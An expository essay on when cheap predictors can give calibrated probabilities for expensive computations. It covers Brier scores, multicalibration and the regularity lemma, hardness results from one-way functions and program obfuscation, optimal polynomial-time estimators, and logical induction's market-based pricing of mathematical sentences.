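# Can a Cheap Model Give Calibrated Predictions of an Expensive Computation?

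## What it means to predict a computation with calibrated probabilities

Some computations take too much time or money to run whenever someone wants the answer. A detailed climate simulation can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and training a large neural network can cost many millions of dollars. The program and its input determine the answer, but people can try to predict it without running the program. Mathematicians estimate how many primes of a special kind lie below a bound, engineers fit fast statistical models to slow simulators, and AI developers use small training runs to forecast large ones. These predictions are often expressed as probabilities, and the main question is when to trust them.

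The *target computation* is the expensive computation whose output someone wants to predict. A *cheap predictor* is any procedure that forecasts this output using less compute than the target, such as a formula, a rule of thumb or a trained neural network.

### A probability for a settled fact

The trillionth decimal digit of π has one value, and some people know it. Yasumasa Kanada computed π well past that point, and Science News reported that digit number 1,241,100,000,000 is a 5. *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026) reports that the record at the end of 2025 was 314 trillion digits, from a calculation that ran for about 102 days on a single server. Someone who has neither the digits nor the server would sensibly give a 50% probability that the trillionth digit is even.

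Nothing about the digit is random, so the 50% has to describe something else. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, imagine a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because a coin toss that we did not see determined the input, and then no amount of thinking will help. But we may also know exactly what the computer is working out, say whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and simply not have done the sum. This is *logical uncertainty*: uncertainty about a fact that logic or computation already settles but that the reasoner has not worked out. More thinking reduces it, with no new observation of the world. (Textbook probability theory leaves no room for it, because it demands certainty about everything that follows from what one knows, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience.)

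Such a probability can be interpreted in several ways. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, treats it as a fair bet on an unproved statement, made by someone with limited computing resources. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats every probability as the output of some prediction method. The event need not be in the future, and the world may be deterministic, as long as the method has no access to the answer. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, by Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), the definition requires the algorithm that assigns the probability to finish within a bounded running time. This seems the right way to think about the π example, because the 50% depends on the available computation as well as the digit. With 102 days and a large server, the probability becomes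 0 or 1.

### Calibration and the reference class

Judging whether 50% was a good forecast takes many digits. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it assigns p. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example that roughly 70% of a model's 70% predictions should turn out positive. As Höltgen stresses, the sum of the probabilities in a calibrated set is the number of events that will occur, but it doesn't identify which ones.

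The *reference class* is the set of cases over which one measures calibration. For the digits of π, the evidence that a forecast of "50% even" is calibrated is very strong. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, counted the digits in the first 22.4 trillion places and found frequencies consistent with each digit appearing equally often. In Kanada's first 800 billion digits, 7 occurs 79,999,775,965 times, so a forecast of 10% for "this digit is a 7" misses the true frequency by about three parts in a million. Nobody has proved that the pattern continues, so calibration for digits not yet computed is an extrapolation. According to MathWorld, it is also unknown whether π is normal, meaning that every block of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence.

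The forecast is also useless for predicting a particular digit. Someone who knows nothing about π could say 50% every time. Similarly, for any yes-or-no question, predicting the base rate (the overall frequency of "yes") for every case gives calibrated forecasts.

Checking calibration takes a fair number of cases. Suppose a predictor's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population. Höltgen gives a bound showing that the average error in a random sample of 200 cases will be smaller than 0.05 at most about a tenth of the time. With 500 cases, this happens at most 0.4% of the time. So a few hundred checks will usually reveal an error this large. The bound no longer applies under *distribution shift*, when people use the predictor on cases that differ from those on which it was built or checked.

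### Sharpness and the Brier score

The constant forecast lacks *sharpness*, because its probabilities never move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. Höltgen notes that it is harder to stay calibrated while making more informative predictions.

The *Brier score* measures both at once. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. To see where a score comes from, group the cases by predicted probability. Let group k have predicted probability pₖ, contain a share wₖ of all cases, and have observed frequency oₖ. Let o be the base rate. Then

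Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated predictor. The sum after the minus sign is the *resolution*, which measures how well the predictor sorts cases into groups with different actual frequencies. The last term is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the question and not on the predictor. For a calibrated predictor, resolution is sharpness measured in squares. For an overconfident predictor, sharpness can be much larger than resolution, because the predicted probabilities can spread out much further than the actual frequencies do.

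### A worked example with prime numbers

By the prime number theorem, the density of primes near N is about 1/ln N, which is 1/27.63, or 3.62%, for whole numbers near 10¹². A predictor that gives every such number a 3.62% chance of being prime is calibrated. A second calibrated predictor checks the last digit. It gives even numbers 0, because no even number of this size is prime, and odd numbers 7.24%, double the base rate. Another also adds up the digits to test for divisibility by 3. It gives 10.86% to the one-third of numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and 0 to the rest.

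| What the predictor checks | Probabilities | Resolution | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.62% for all | 0 | 0.0349 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 0 or 7.24% | 0.0013 | 0.0336 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 0 or 10.86% | 0.0026 | 0.0323 |

All three predictors are calibrated, and the base-rate uncertainty is 0.0349 throughout, so the whole improvement comes from resolution, gained with a little arithmetic. Dividing by all 25 primes below 100 leaves about 12% of the numbers, each with about a 30% chance of being prime, and lowers the score further, to about 0.025. Dividing by every prime up to a million determines which numbers are prime and lowers the score to 0, but by then the predictor is doing the target computation.

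The small gaps in the table matter when choosing which numbers to test. They are small mostly because primes are rare, so even a forecast that gives every number the same probability is usually nearly right. Someone testing random candidates until they find a prime needs about 28 tests on average with no sorting, 14 after discarding even numbers, and 9 after also discarding multiples of 3. *CrystalJev* (2026), which predicts which candidate materials merit a compute-intensive physics calculation, gives the general rule: if a hit is worth 1 and an attempt costs c, attempt a case exactly when its calibrated probability is at least c. If a test costs 5% of what a prime is worth, a forecaster who gives every number 3.62% never tests anything, while one who checks parity tests every odd number and makes a net gain on average.

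Overconfidence can erase this gain. If a predictor checks divisibility by 2 and 3 but assigns 20% instead of 10.86% to numbers divisible by neither, its resolution is still 0.0026, but it now has a calibration error of 0.0028. Its Brier score is 0.0350, slightly worse than that of the predictor that checks nothing.

The example also shows that calibration depends on the reference class. The flat 3.62% prediction is calibrated over all numbers near 10¹² but wrong for the odd ones, where the true rate is twice as high. If the people who ask about primes mostly ask about odd numbers, its calibration is of no use to them. We can require calibration on many overlapping classes at once, and complexity theorists study predictors whose errors no test with bounded computation can detect.

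### Expected calibration error and coverage

Studies of machine-learning models often report the *expected calibration error* (ECE). This groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The overconfident prime predictor is off by 9.14 percentage points on a third of its cases and by 0 on the rest, so its ECE is about 3 points. ECE doesn't measure sharpness, so the constant base-rate forecast gets a perfect 0. It also depends on the choice of bins, since errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. A low ECE reported without a Brier score, or some other measure of how informative the predictions are, is weak evidence that a predictor is good.

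When the output is a quantity, such as a temperature or the final error of a training run, forecasters usually give intervals. *Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside them, and a forecaster's 80% intervals should have a coverage of 80%. A forecaster can also cheat here, by giving an infinitely wide interval four times out of five and one so narrow that it almost always misses the fifth time. Coverage therefore means little without the width of the intervals, which is the counterpart of sharpness for probabilities.

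### Counting the cost

"Cheap" can mean that the predictor takes little work to build, that each prediction takes little computing, or that a predictor that learns from examples needs few runs of the target computation. Producing those examples often takes the most resources of the three.

Suppose one run of a simulator takes 100 hours of computer time. A team runs it 200 times to collect examples, then uses another 1,000 hours to fit a fast statistical model to them (an *emulator*, or surrogate model). This takes 21,000 hours in total. Each prediction then takes one hour instead of 100, so the emulator saves time overall from the 213th prediction on. If the team also runs the simulator on 500 new cases to check calibration, it takes 718 predictions to save time overall. The check requires new cases because a model can look well calibrated on the cases used to fit it.

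*CrystalJev* uses little computation by most measures. Its small predictors train in minutes on an ordinary processor, and they take their input from a single pass through a larger pretrained model. But someone had to train that larger model and work out the right answers for the labelled materials used to calibrate the predictors. A laboratory that already has the model and the labels can fairly ignore this earlier work, but a comparison between methods should include it.

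The amount of computation needed for a single prediction also varies. If a model answers only yes or no, we can estimate a probability by asking it many times and taking the fraction of yes answers. Even with 100 answers, this estimate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* argues that this is wasteful when other models output a calibrated probability in one pass.

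The fair comparison for a predictor is the known method that gets the true answer with the least compute. By that standard, the primality example is only an illustration, since modern algorithms test a number near 10¹² in a tiny fraction of a second.

### Exact outputs, summaries and averages

How hard a computation is to predict depends heavily on what we want to know about its output. The exact output may be a long string of text or a million numbers, and a predictor has to spread its probability over all the possibilities. A summary of the output can be far easier to predict. For example, nobody knows how to predict a single late digit of π with better than 10% accuracy using little computation. Yet treating the digits as random gives a very good forecast of the number of 7s among the first 800 billion. The forecast is 80 billion, with a standard deviation of about 268,000, and Kanada's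 count was 224,035 below 80 billion.

A prediction can also concern an average over many inputs, such as the fraction of numbers near 10¹² that are prime or how often a neural network gives a certain answer. The standard method is *Monte Carlo sampling*, running the program on random inputs and averaging the results. Its error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of runs, so each additional correct digit takes about a hundred times as many runs. Razeto and Rossi used the digits of π to generate random points in a square and counted how many fell inside a quarter circle, a share that should equal π/4. With 22.4 trillion points, they estimated π as 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. Sampling also tends to miss rare events. If a program fails on one input in a million, a thousand random runs will almost certainly show no failure.

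The alternative is a *mechanistic estimate*, which is an estimate of the program's behaviour derived from its structure, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like sampled ones. The 3.62% figure is a mechanistic estimate because it comes from a theorem about primes and required no testing of numbers. But it is an average over inputs, which for a yes-or-no question is the base rate. A good estimate of the base rate is a calibrated forecast for any input drawn at random, but it has no sharpness because it is the same for every input.

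## What complexity theory guarantees and rules out

The flat 3.62% forecast for primes near 10¹² is calibrated overall, but not on the odd numbers alone. Forecasting 7.24% for odd numbers and 0 for even ones passes that check but fails on multiples of 3. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, has a general result on how many such checks a low-compute predictor can pass, however much compute the target computation needs.

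### The regularity lemma

We write g(x) for the target's answer on input x (1 for yes, 0 for no) and h(x) for the predicted probability. A *test* f gives each input a weight between −1 and 1. For example, a test for odd numbers gives odd numbers weight 1 and even numbers weight 0. The test finds a bias if the average of f(x)(g(x) − h(x)) over all inputs is above e or below −e, where e is a tolerance that we choose in advance.

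In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved the *regularity lemma*. For any target g, any class of tests and any e above 0, there is a predictor in which no test of the class finds a bias, and this predictor is only moderately more complex than the tests. One of their two proofs builds the predictor by repeated correction. In its simplest form it goes like this:

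1. Start with h(x) = 1/2 for every input. The Brier score is then 1/4.
2. Look for a test f for which the average of f(g − h) is above e. (If the average is below −e, use −f.) If there is no such test, stop.
3. Otherwise replace h by h + e·f, cutting off values below 0 or above 1, and return to step 2.

Before the cut-off, a correction lowers the squared error on an input by 2e·f(g − h) − e²f². The first term averages more than 2e², and the second subtracts at most e², so the Brier score falls by more than e². The cut-off never raises the error, because g is always between 0 and 1. Since the score starts at 1/4 and cannot go below 0, there are at most 1/(4e²) corrections, or 100 for e = 0.05.

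For the primes, with e = 0.01 and three tests, one each for all numbers, odd numbers and even numbers, the procedure starts with a forecast of 50% for every number. The first 46 corrections lower this to 4%. Two more raise the forecast for odd numbers to 6%, and another two lower the forecast for even numbers to 2%. No test then finds a bias, so the procedure stops after 50 of the 2,500 corrections that the bound allows. The true rates are 7.24% for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers, so the forecasts are only roughly right.

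The guarantee is weak for small groups, because the test for a group that makes up a share w of all inputs detects only biases larger than e/w. With e = 0.05, the procedure would stop at a prediction of 5% for every number, odd or even, and the guarantee would allow any bias in a group with less than 5% of the inputs.

To make a prediction, we have to run every test that led to a correction. At e = 0.05 this means at most 100 tests, however long the target takes to compute. The lemma guarantees only that no test in the class can separate the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low. It doesn't guarantee accuracy. As Trevisan and colleagues stress, it applies even to a completely random g, for which no small predictor can do much better than chance. But they do show that, for a yes-or-no target, the predictor's average error is at most about twice that of any function in the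 class.

### Stronger guarantees and what they cost

Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023) explain in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* that researchers in algorithmic fairness arrived at the same condition independently. These researchers call it *multiaccuracy*, and it requires the average prediction on every group in a given list to match the actual frequency, up to the tolerance.

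Multiaccuracy doesn't imply calibration. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lee and colleagues (2023) give an example with two equally common inputs, each with a "yes" outcome half the time. A predictor assigns "yes" a probability of 0 on one input and 1 on the other. If the only test covers the whole population, the predictor passes because its average prediction of 1/2 is correct, even though both probabilities are wrong.

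*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, closes this gap by requiring calibration within every group on the list. Among group members who receive the prediction v, a fraction of about v must have the outcome. Casacuberta and colleagues describe this as dividing the inputs into about 1/e parts so that, on all but very small parts, none of the tests can reliably distinguish the target from a coin with a fixed bias.

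They derive a consequence that helps interpret a calibrated 10%. Suppose the target outputs "yes" on 10% of the inputs in some part. Then at least a fifth of that part forms a "hardcore" set, on which the tests can do barely better than guessing, and the target outputs "no" on nearly all the other inputs. The 10% is therefore a mixture of near-certain no's and near coin flips, and a predictor limited to these tests can't tell the two kinds of input apart.

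Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put these conditions on one scale. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's probabilities, and the program passes if the board can't tell which it has. At the lowest level the board sees only files and outcomes, which is nearly the same as multiaccuracy. If it also sees the prediction for each patient, the condition becomes multicalibration. The third level lets it ask for predictions about other, invented patients, and the fourth gives it the predictor's own code. (This is the code of the predictor, not of the target.)

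The table gives upper bounds on the predictor's size in logic gates, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. Here s is the size of the largest test, d is the length of an input in bits, q is the number of queries, and c is a constant. The first three rows follow *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026), and the last two follow Dwork and colleagues.

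| Guarantee | What a test can use | Size of the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiaccuracy | Input and outcome | s/e² |
| Multiaccuracy plus overall calibration | The same, plus one calibration check | s/e² + 1/e³ |
| Multicalibration (a strict form) | Also the prediction for that input | s/e⁴ |
| Outcome indistinguishability with queries | Also predictions for q other inputs | s·q^(c/e²) |
| Outcome indistinguishability with code | The predictor's full code | d^(2^(c/e²)) |

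Overall calibration adds little computation, and multicalibration adds somewhat more, though looser definitions bring the total back to about s/e². Queries increase it sharply. With ten queries, e = 0.1 and c = 1, the factor q^(c/e²) is already 10¹⁰⁰.

Better proofs probably can't remove this jump. Dwork and colleagues construct a series of cheap tests that force the predictor to do expensive work. The first test computes a moderately hard function and checks the predictor's answers on one region of inputs. The second checks a harder function on another region, but without computing it from scratch. It breaks each hard question into several moderately hard ones and asks the predictor for the answers to those. Each later test builds on the previous region in the same way. Every test stays cheap, yet a predictor that passes them all must have computed the hardest function in the series. The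 argument assumes that a well-studied counting problem on networks is as hard as the known algorithms suggest. If so, passing tests with queries can cost almost as much as running the target. (Prover-estimator debate, a proposal for supervising strong AI systems, also depends on probabilities that a bounded opponent cannot fault.)

### Fooling tests larger than the predictor

In the regularity lemma, the predictor is larger than the tests, and for a long time this looked unavoidable. Trevisan and colleagues proved that for any size s, some target computable at a size only somewhat larger than s has almost no correlation with any predictor of size s. The target is therefore a test that all of these predictors fail.

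That argument fixes the size before picking the target. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) picks the target first. It shows that for every target there is a size s and a predictor of that size that fools all tests of size up to s¹⁰⁰, with a tolerance of 0.1. The paper calls such a predictor a *supersimulator* and credits the 2020 work on outcome indistinguishability with implicitly proving that one exists.

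The simpler of the proofs in Dwork and Tankala uses the same correction loop, except that after each correction the class of tests expands to include everything up to the hundredth power of the current predictor's size. The squared error still falls by a fixed amount each time, whichever class the test came from, so the loop has to stop. When it does, no test in the current class detects a bias, even though the class includes tests far larger than the predictor. The predictor is also approximately calibrated, because a larger test can compute the prediction and check it.

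The drawback is the size s, which for inputs of n bits lies between n and n to the power 10³⁰⁰, depending on the target. The theorem is interesting because this upper limit is the same for every target, but nobody will build a predictor this way.

### Existence and search

All these theorems guarantee that a predictor exists. Finding it requires step 2 of the loop, the search for a test that detects a bias, and this search poses two difficulties.

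Estimating a test's bias requires inputs with known answers, and each answer usually requires a run of the target. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 39,000 answers are enough to estimate the biases of 1,000 tests to within 0.025 each, with 99% confidence. About 61,000 are enough for a million tests, so the amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of tests.

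The search also takes computation, and the amount grows much faster. A computer can easily go through a million tests, but not through all circuits with up to 1,000 gates. Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning the predictor from examples can be infeasible even when the target is itself in the class of tests. For example, the target may be a function that is quick to compute with a secret key. The target would itself be a good predictor, but examples of its answers don't reveal the key. Many learning algorithms in this field avoid the problem by assuming access to a subroutine that does the search.

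### When the calibrated answer is a coin flip

For some targets from cryptography, no efficient predictor does better than the base rate. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is fast, but recovering them from the product appears to take far longer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

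Suppose someone picks a random string of bits x, computes y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and publishes y together with a random list of positions in x. The question is whether x has an odd number of 1s at those positions. If f never gives the same output for two inputs, y determines the answer, so the uncertainty is purely logical. The person who chose x can compute the answer quickly. Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that any efficient predictor that sees only the published information and does noticeably better than guessing could be used to invert f efficiently.

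So the calibrated answer is 1/2, and more confident answers score worse on average. A forecaster who says 70% or 30% on such questions can expect a Brier score of 0.29 instead of 0.25. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, uses one-way functions in the same way to construct problems where no efficient algorithm can do better than always answering 1/2.

### Reading the answer off the code

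A reader who has the target's code can answer a question about one input by running the program, given enough compute. But many questions concern all possible inputs, such as whether a program ever outputs 1, and the code can be useless for answering them.

The argument uses a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Consider a program that stores a 2,000-bit string z. It runs the generator on a 1,000-bit input and outputs 1 if the result equals z, and 0 otherwise. If the programmer chose z at random, almost certainly no input produces a 1. If the programmer instead made z by running the generator on a secret seed, the program outputs 1 when given that seed. No efficient reader can tell the two kinds of program apart, even with the complete code,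 because doing so would distinguish the generator's strings from random ones. If there are equal numbers of both kinds, the calibrated probability for such a reader that a given program can ever output 1 is therefore 1/2.

*Program obfuscation* extends this to ordinary programs. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021), Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to construct one from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied.

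Suppose we add the check against a random z to any program, as a trigger for some different behaviour, and obfuscate the result. The trigger never fires, so no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an obfuscated copy of the original. If we then replace the random z with one made from a secret seed, efficient algorithms still can't tell the difference, but some input now triggers the other behaviour. So no efficient method can detect hidden triggers in arbitrary code.

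Obfuscation doesn't hide a program's average behaviour, which anyone can estimate by running the program on random inputs. It hides behaviour too rare for sampling to find, which is where a mechanistic estimate would be most valuable. The result is also limited to programs that someone deliberately made unreadable, and it leaves open how often ordinary programs or trained neural networks are unreadable in this way. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input length. That definition is too coarse to determine whether a particular simulation can be forecast with 1% of its compute.

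### Expected values for bounded reasoners

Most questions lie somewhere between a coin flip and a solved problem. Kosoy defines what the right probability is for them, starting from a car with the licence plate 7614829. A friend bets that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and ruling out divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 in one's head raises the chance to roughly 22%, which makes the bet well worth taking. (It loses, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

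An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* is defined for a set of questions with a probability distribution over them. It is a polynomial-time algorithm whose average squared error, or Brier score, on those questions is as low as that of any other polynomial-time algorithm, up to a difference that becomes negligible as the questions get larger.

Calibration follows almost automatically from optimality. Suppose the estimator gives 70% on a tenth of the questions, and the event happens in only 60% of those cases. Changing every 70% to 60% gives an algorithm that is just as fast and has a Brier score lower by 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, so the original wasn't optimal. Kosoy proves a careful version of this and shows that the estimates satisfy other laws of probability. The estimates for two events that can't both happen add up to the estimate that one of them happens. Dividing the estimate for "A and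 B" by the estimate for "B" gives a good estimate of A given B, as long as B isn't too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ only slightly on average.

One form of Kosoy's condition requires that no efficient algorithm's output correlates with the estimator's errors. This is the regularity lemma's condition with all efficient algorithms as the tests.

Here too, proving that a good estimator exists is easier than finding one. An optimal estimator exists for every problem if the algorithm may use a short "advice" string that depends on the size of the problem but not on the particular question. The proof is close to a trick, since the advice is simply the best short program. Without advice, Kosoy constructs an optimal estimator for problems where one can efficiently generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator generates many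 solved examples, runs every sufficiently short program on them, and uses the program with the lowest squared error. This takes polynomial time only because the maximum program length grows like the logarithm of the problem size. For some other problems, no optimal estimator exists without advice.

I think this is the clearest account of what a probability for a computation should mean, but it rarely gives the actual probability. Proving that 22% is optimal for the licence plate would require showing that no efficient algorithm does better, but fast primality tests do. The theory also covers only questions drawn from a distribution, whereas logical inductors, the subject of the next section, assign probabilities to every sentence of a formal language.

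### Summaries that are easier than the details

The hardness results above concern particular questions about a computation, and other questions about the same computation may be easy. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied this in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) using elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce patterns that no one knows a shortcut for predicting, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation.

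To find *coarse-grained* versions, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and searched for a simple rule that correctly updates the coarse cells without using the details inside the blocks. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110.

Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. From a random start this produces an irregular pattern. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether each block is entirely black. Checking the cases shows that three adjacent black cells can arise only from five one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black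 at the start. To predict a block after 30 steps, a full simulation needs 960 cell updates. With the coarse rule, we only check whether the 63 cells centred on the block were all black at the start, and in a random row we can usually stop after two or three cells because one of them is white.

Predicting this summary does save computation, but the summary contains little information. From a random start, the chance that a given block is all black after 30 steps is about 1 in 10¹⁹, so the answer is practically always no. A summary of Rule 110, which can run any program, can contain even less. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can never appear in Rule 110 after the first step, because no earlier row leads to it. A summary that records only whether each block of five cells shows this pattern is therefore perfectly predictable, but it reveals nothing about what the program computes.

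## Logical induction: betting on computations before they finish

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to every sentence of a formal language, from general conjectures to claims such as "this program prints 0 on input 32". The probabilities change from day to day as a theorem prover works through its proofs.

### Logical omniscience

In standard probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. So anyone who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. The same problem arises for programs, because a record of every step of a finished run is a proof of its output. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein, et al., 2016) points out that a distribution that gives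 every theorem probability 1 must therefore give probability 1 to the correct output of every program that halts.

A traditional defence of the rule is the Dutch book argument that people who break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker can set up such bets just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. The bettor would therefore have to know every logical fact to be safe from them.

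The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950 and proposed weaker requirements for reasoners with limited time. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another weakening, in which, roughly, the rule applies only once someone has proved that A implies B. This allows doubt about the digit but doesn't determine what the probability should be before the proof is found. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman had described what someone could believe after thinking forever, which a limited reasoner can try to approach. These beliefs form a *coherent* distribution, which gives every theorem probability 1. If two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

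But coherence in the limit is too weak a requirement for prediction. An algorithm could give arbitrary probabilities to a program's output until it had run the program, and then switch to 0 or 1. *Inductive Coherence* partly fixes this. Suppose a fast program lists triples of claims. Exactly one claim in each triple is true, but the proofs of this are enormously long. At its nth step, an inductively coherent algorithm gives probabilities to the three claims in the nth triple, and their sum must approach 1 as n grows. The algorithm must therefore also learn to give high probability to any series of theorems that a fast program can list. But these conditions concern only logical relations between claims. For a digit of π, they require ten probabilities that add up to about 1, and they don't require those probabilities to match how often each digit occurs.

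### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover adds to its list of proved sentences, and the market publishes new prices.

A *trader* is a program that produces a trading rule for each day. The rule determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. On day n, the trader has computing time polynomial in n.

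To value shares in sentences that the prover hasn't settled, we consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all assignments still possible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

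For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day. Once the prover had settled the sentence, the trader would gain 50 cents a day with no further risk. A trader can also profit without learning which sentences are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of A and B is true, but can never settle either one. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and they are worth at least $10 in every case the prover hasn't ruled out.

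The criterion keeps the Dutch book argument but allows only bookmakers with limited computing time and limited losses.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n it does the following:

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and cuts off any program that exceeds its limit, so nobody has to work out which programs are fast.
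2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget in any case still possible, and stop the copy for good once its budget is gone.
3. Add up the trades of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The result is one combined trader.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars from the day's trades, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

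Such prices always exist because the trading rules must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the trade. We can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation by trying one list of prices after another.

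The combined trader gains less than $1 in total over all days. But if any single trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The combined trader would then receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, minus at most $2 for the other copies' losses. That contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader exploits the market.

For example, in a market with two traders, the first buys 0.6 − p shares of each new sentence at price p and the second buys 0.1 − p, where a negative number means selling. The copies of the first trader have a total weight of 1/2 and those of the second 1/4, so purchases and sales balance at 43 cents. Each dollar the first trader loses halves its remaining weight, so after a loss of $5 its weight is 1/64. If the second trader still has its full weight, the price of the next sentence is then 13 cents.

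### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program lists theorems, producing the nth in time polynomial in n, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Proving it for a given input n may require running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. The price on day n of "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still approaches $1. The sum of the prices of the three possible outputs also approaches $1, even if nothing is known about which one is right.

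The theorem also requires prices to approach $0 or $1 where a fast method can settle the question. For example, the market might price, for each n, the claim that a certain n-digit number is prime. Because fast primality tests exist, the price on day n has to approach $1 for primes and $0 for composites, rather than stay at the base rate of primes.

The calibration theorem covers any series of sentences that a fast program can list and the prover eventually settles. Suppose infinitely many of these sentences have a price between, say, 79 and 81 cents on their own day. If the fraction of true sentences among them converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

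In the second case, forecasts can look badly calibrated even though no fast method could improve on them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether one very distant digit of π is even. Someone who can't compute the digit should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But each block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so at the end of every block, the overall fraction of true sentences is either at least 90% or at most 10%.

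Calibration is more reliable when a fast program can work out the truth of each selected sentence before the next one comes up. If a fast rule, which may depend on the prices, selects infinitely many such sentences from the series, the average difference between price and truth converges to zero. These rules correspond to the tests in the previous section. Because they can use the prices, the result resembles multicalibration against all polynomial-time tests, though it holds only in the limit.

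### The price of a distant digit of π

Let the nth sentence be "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) comes from the Ackermann function, which grows very fast. A(3) is 61, and A(4) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The sentences are *pseudorandom with frequency 1/10* if the fraction of true sentences tends to 1/10 in every infinite subsequence that a fast selection rule picks out. As in the calibration theorem, the rules may use the market's prices. Nobody has proved this for the digits of π, but it is a natural assumption. If it holds, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 10 cents. The same argument works for the other nine digits. Much later, once the prover has settled a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $0 or $1.

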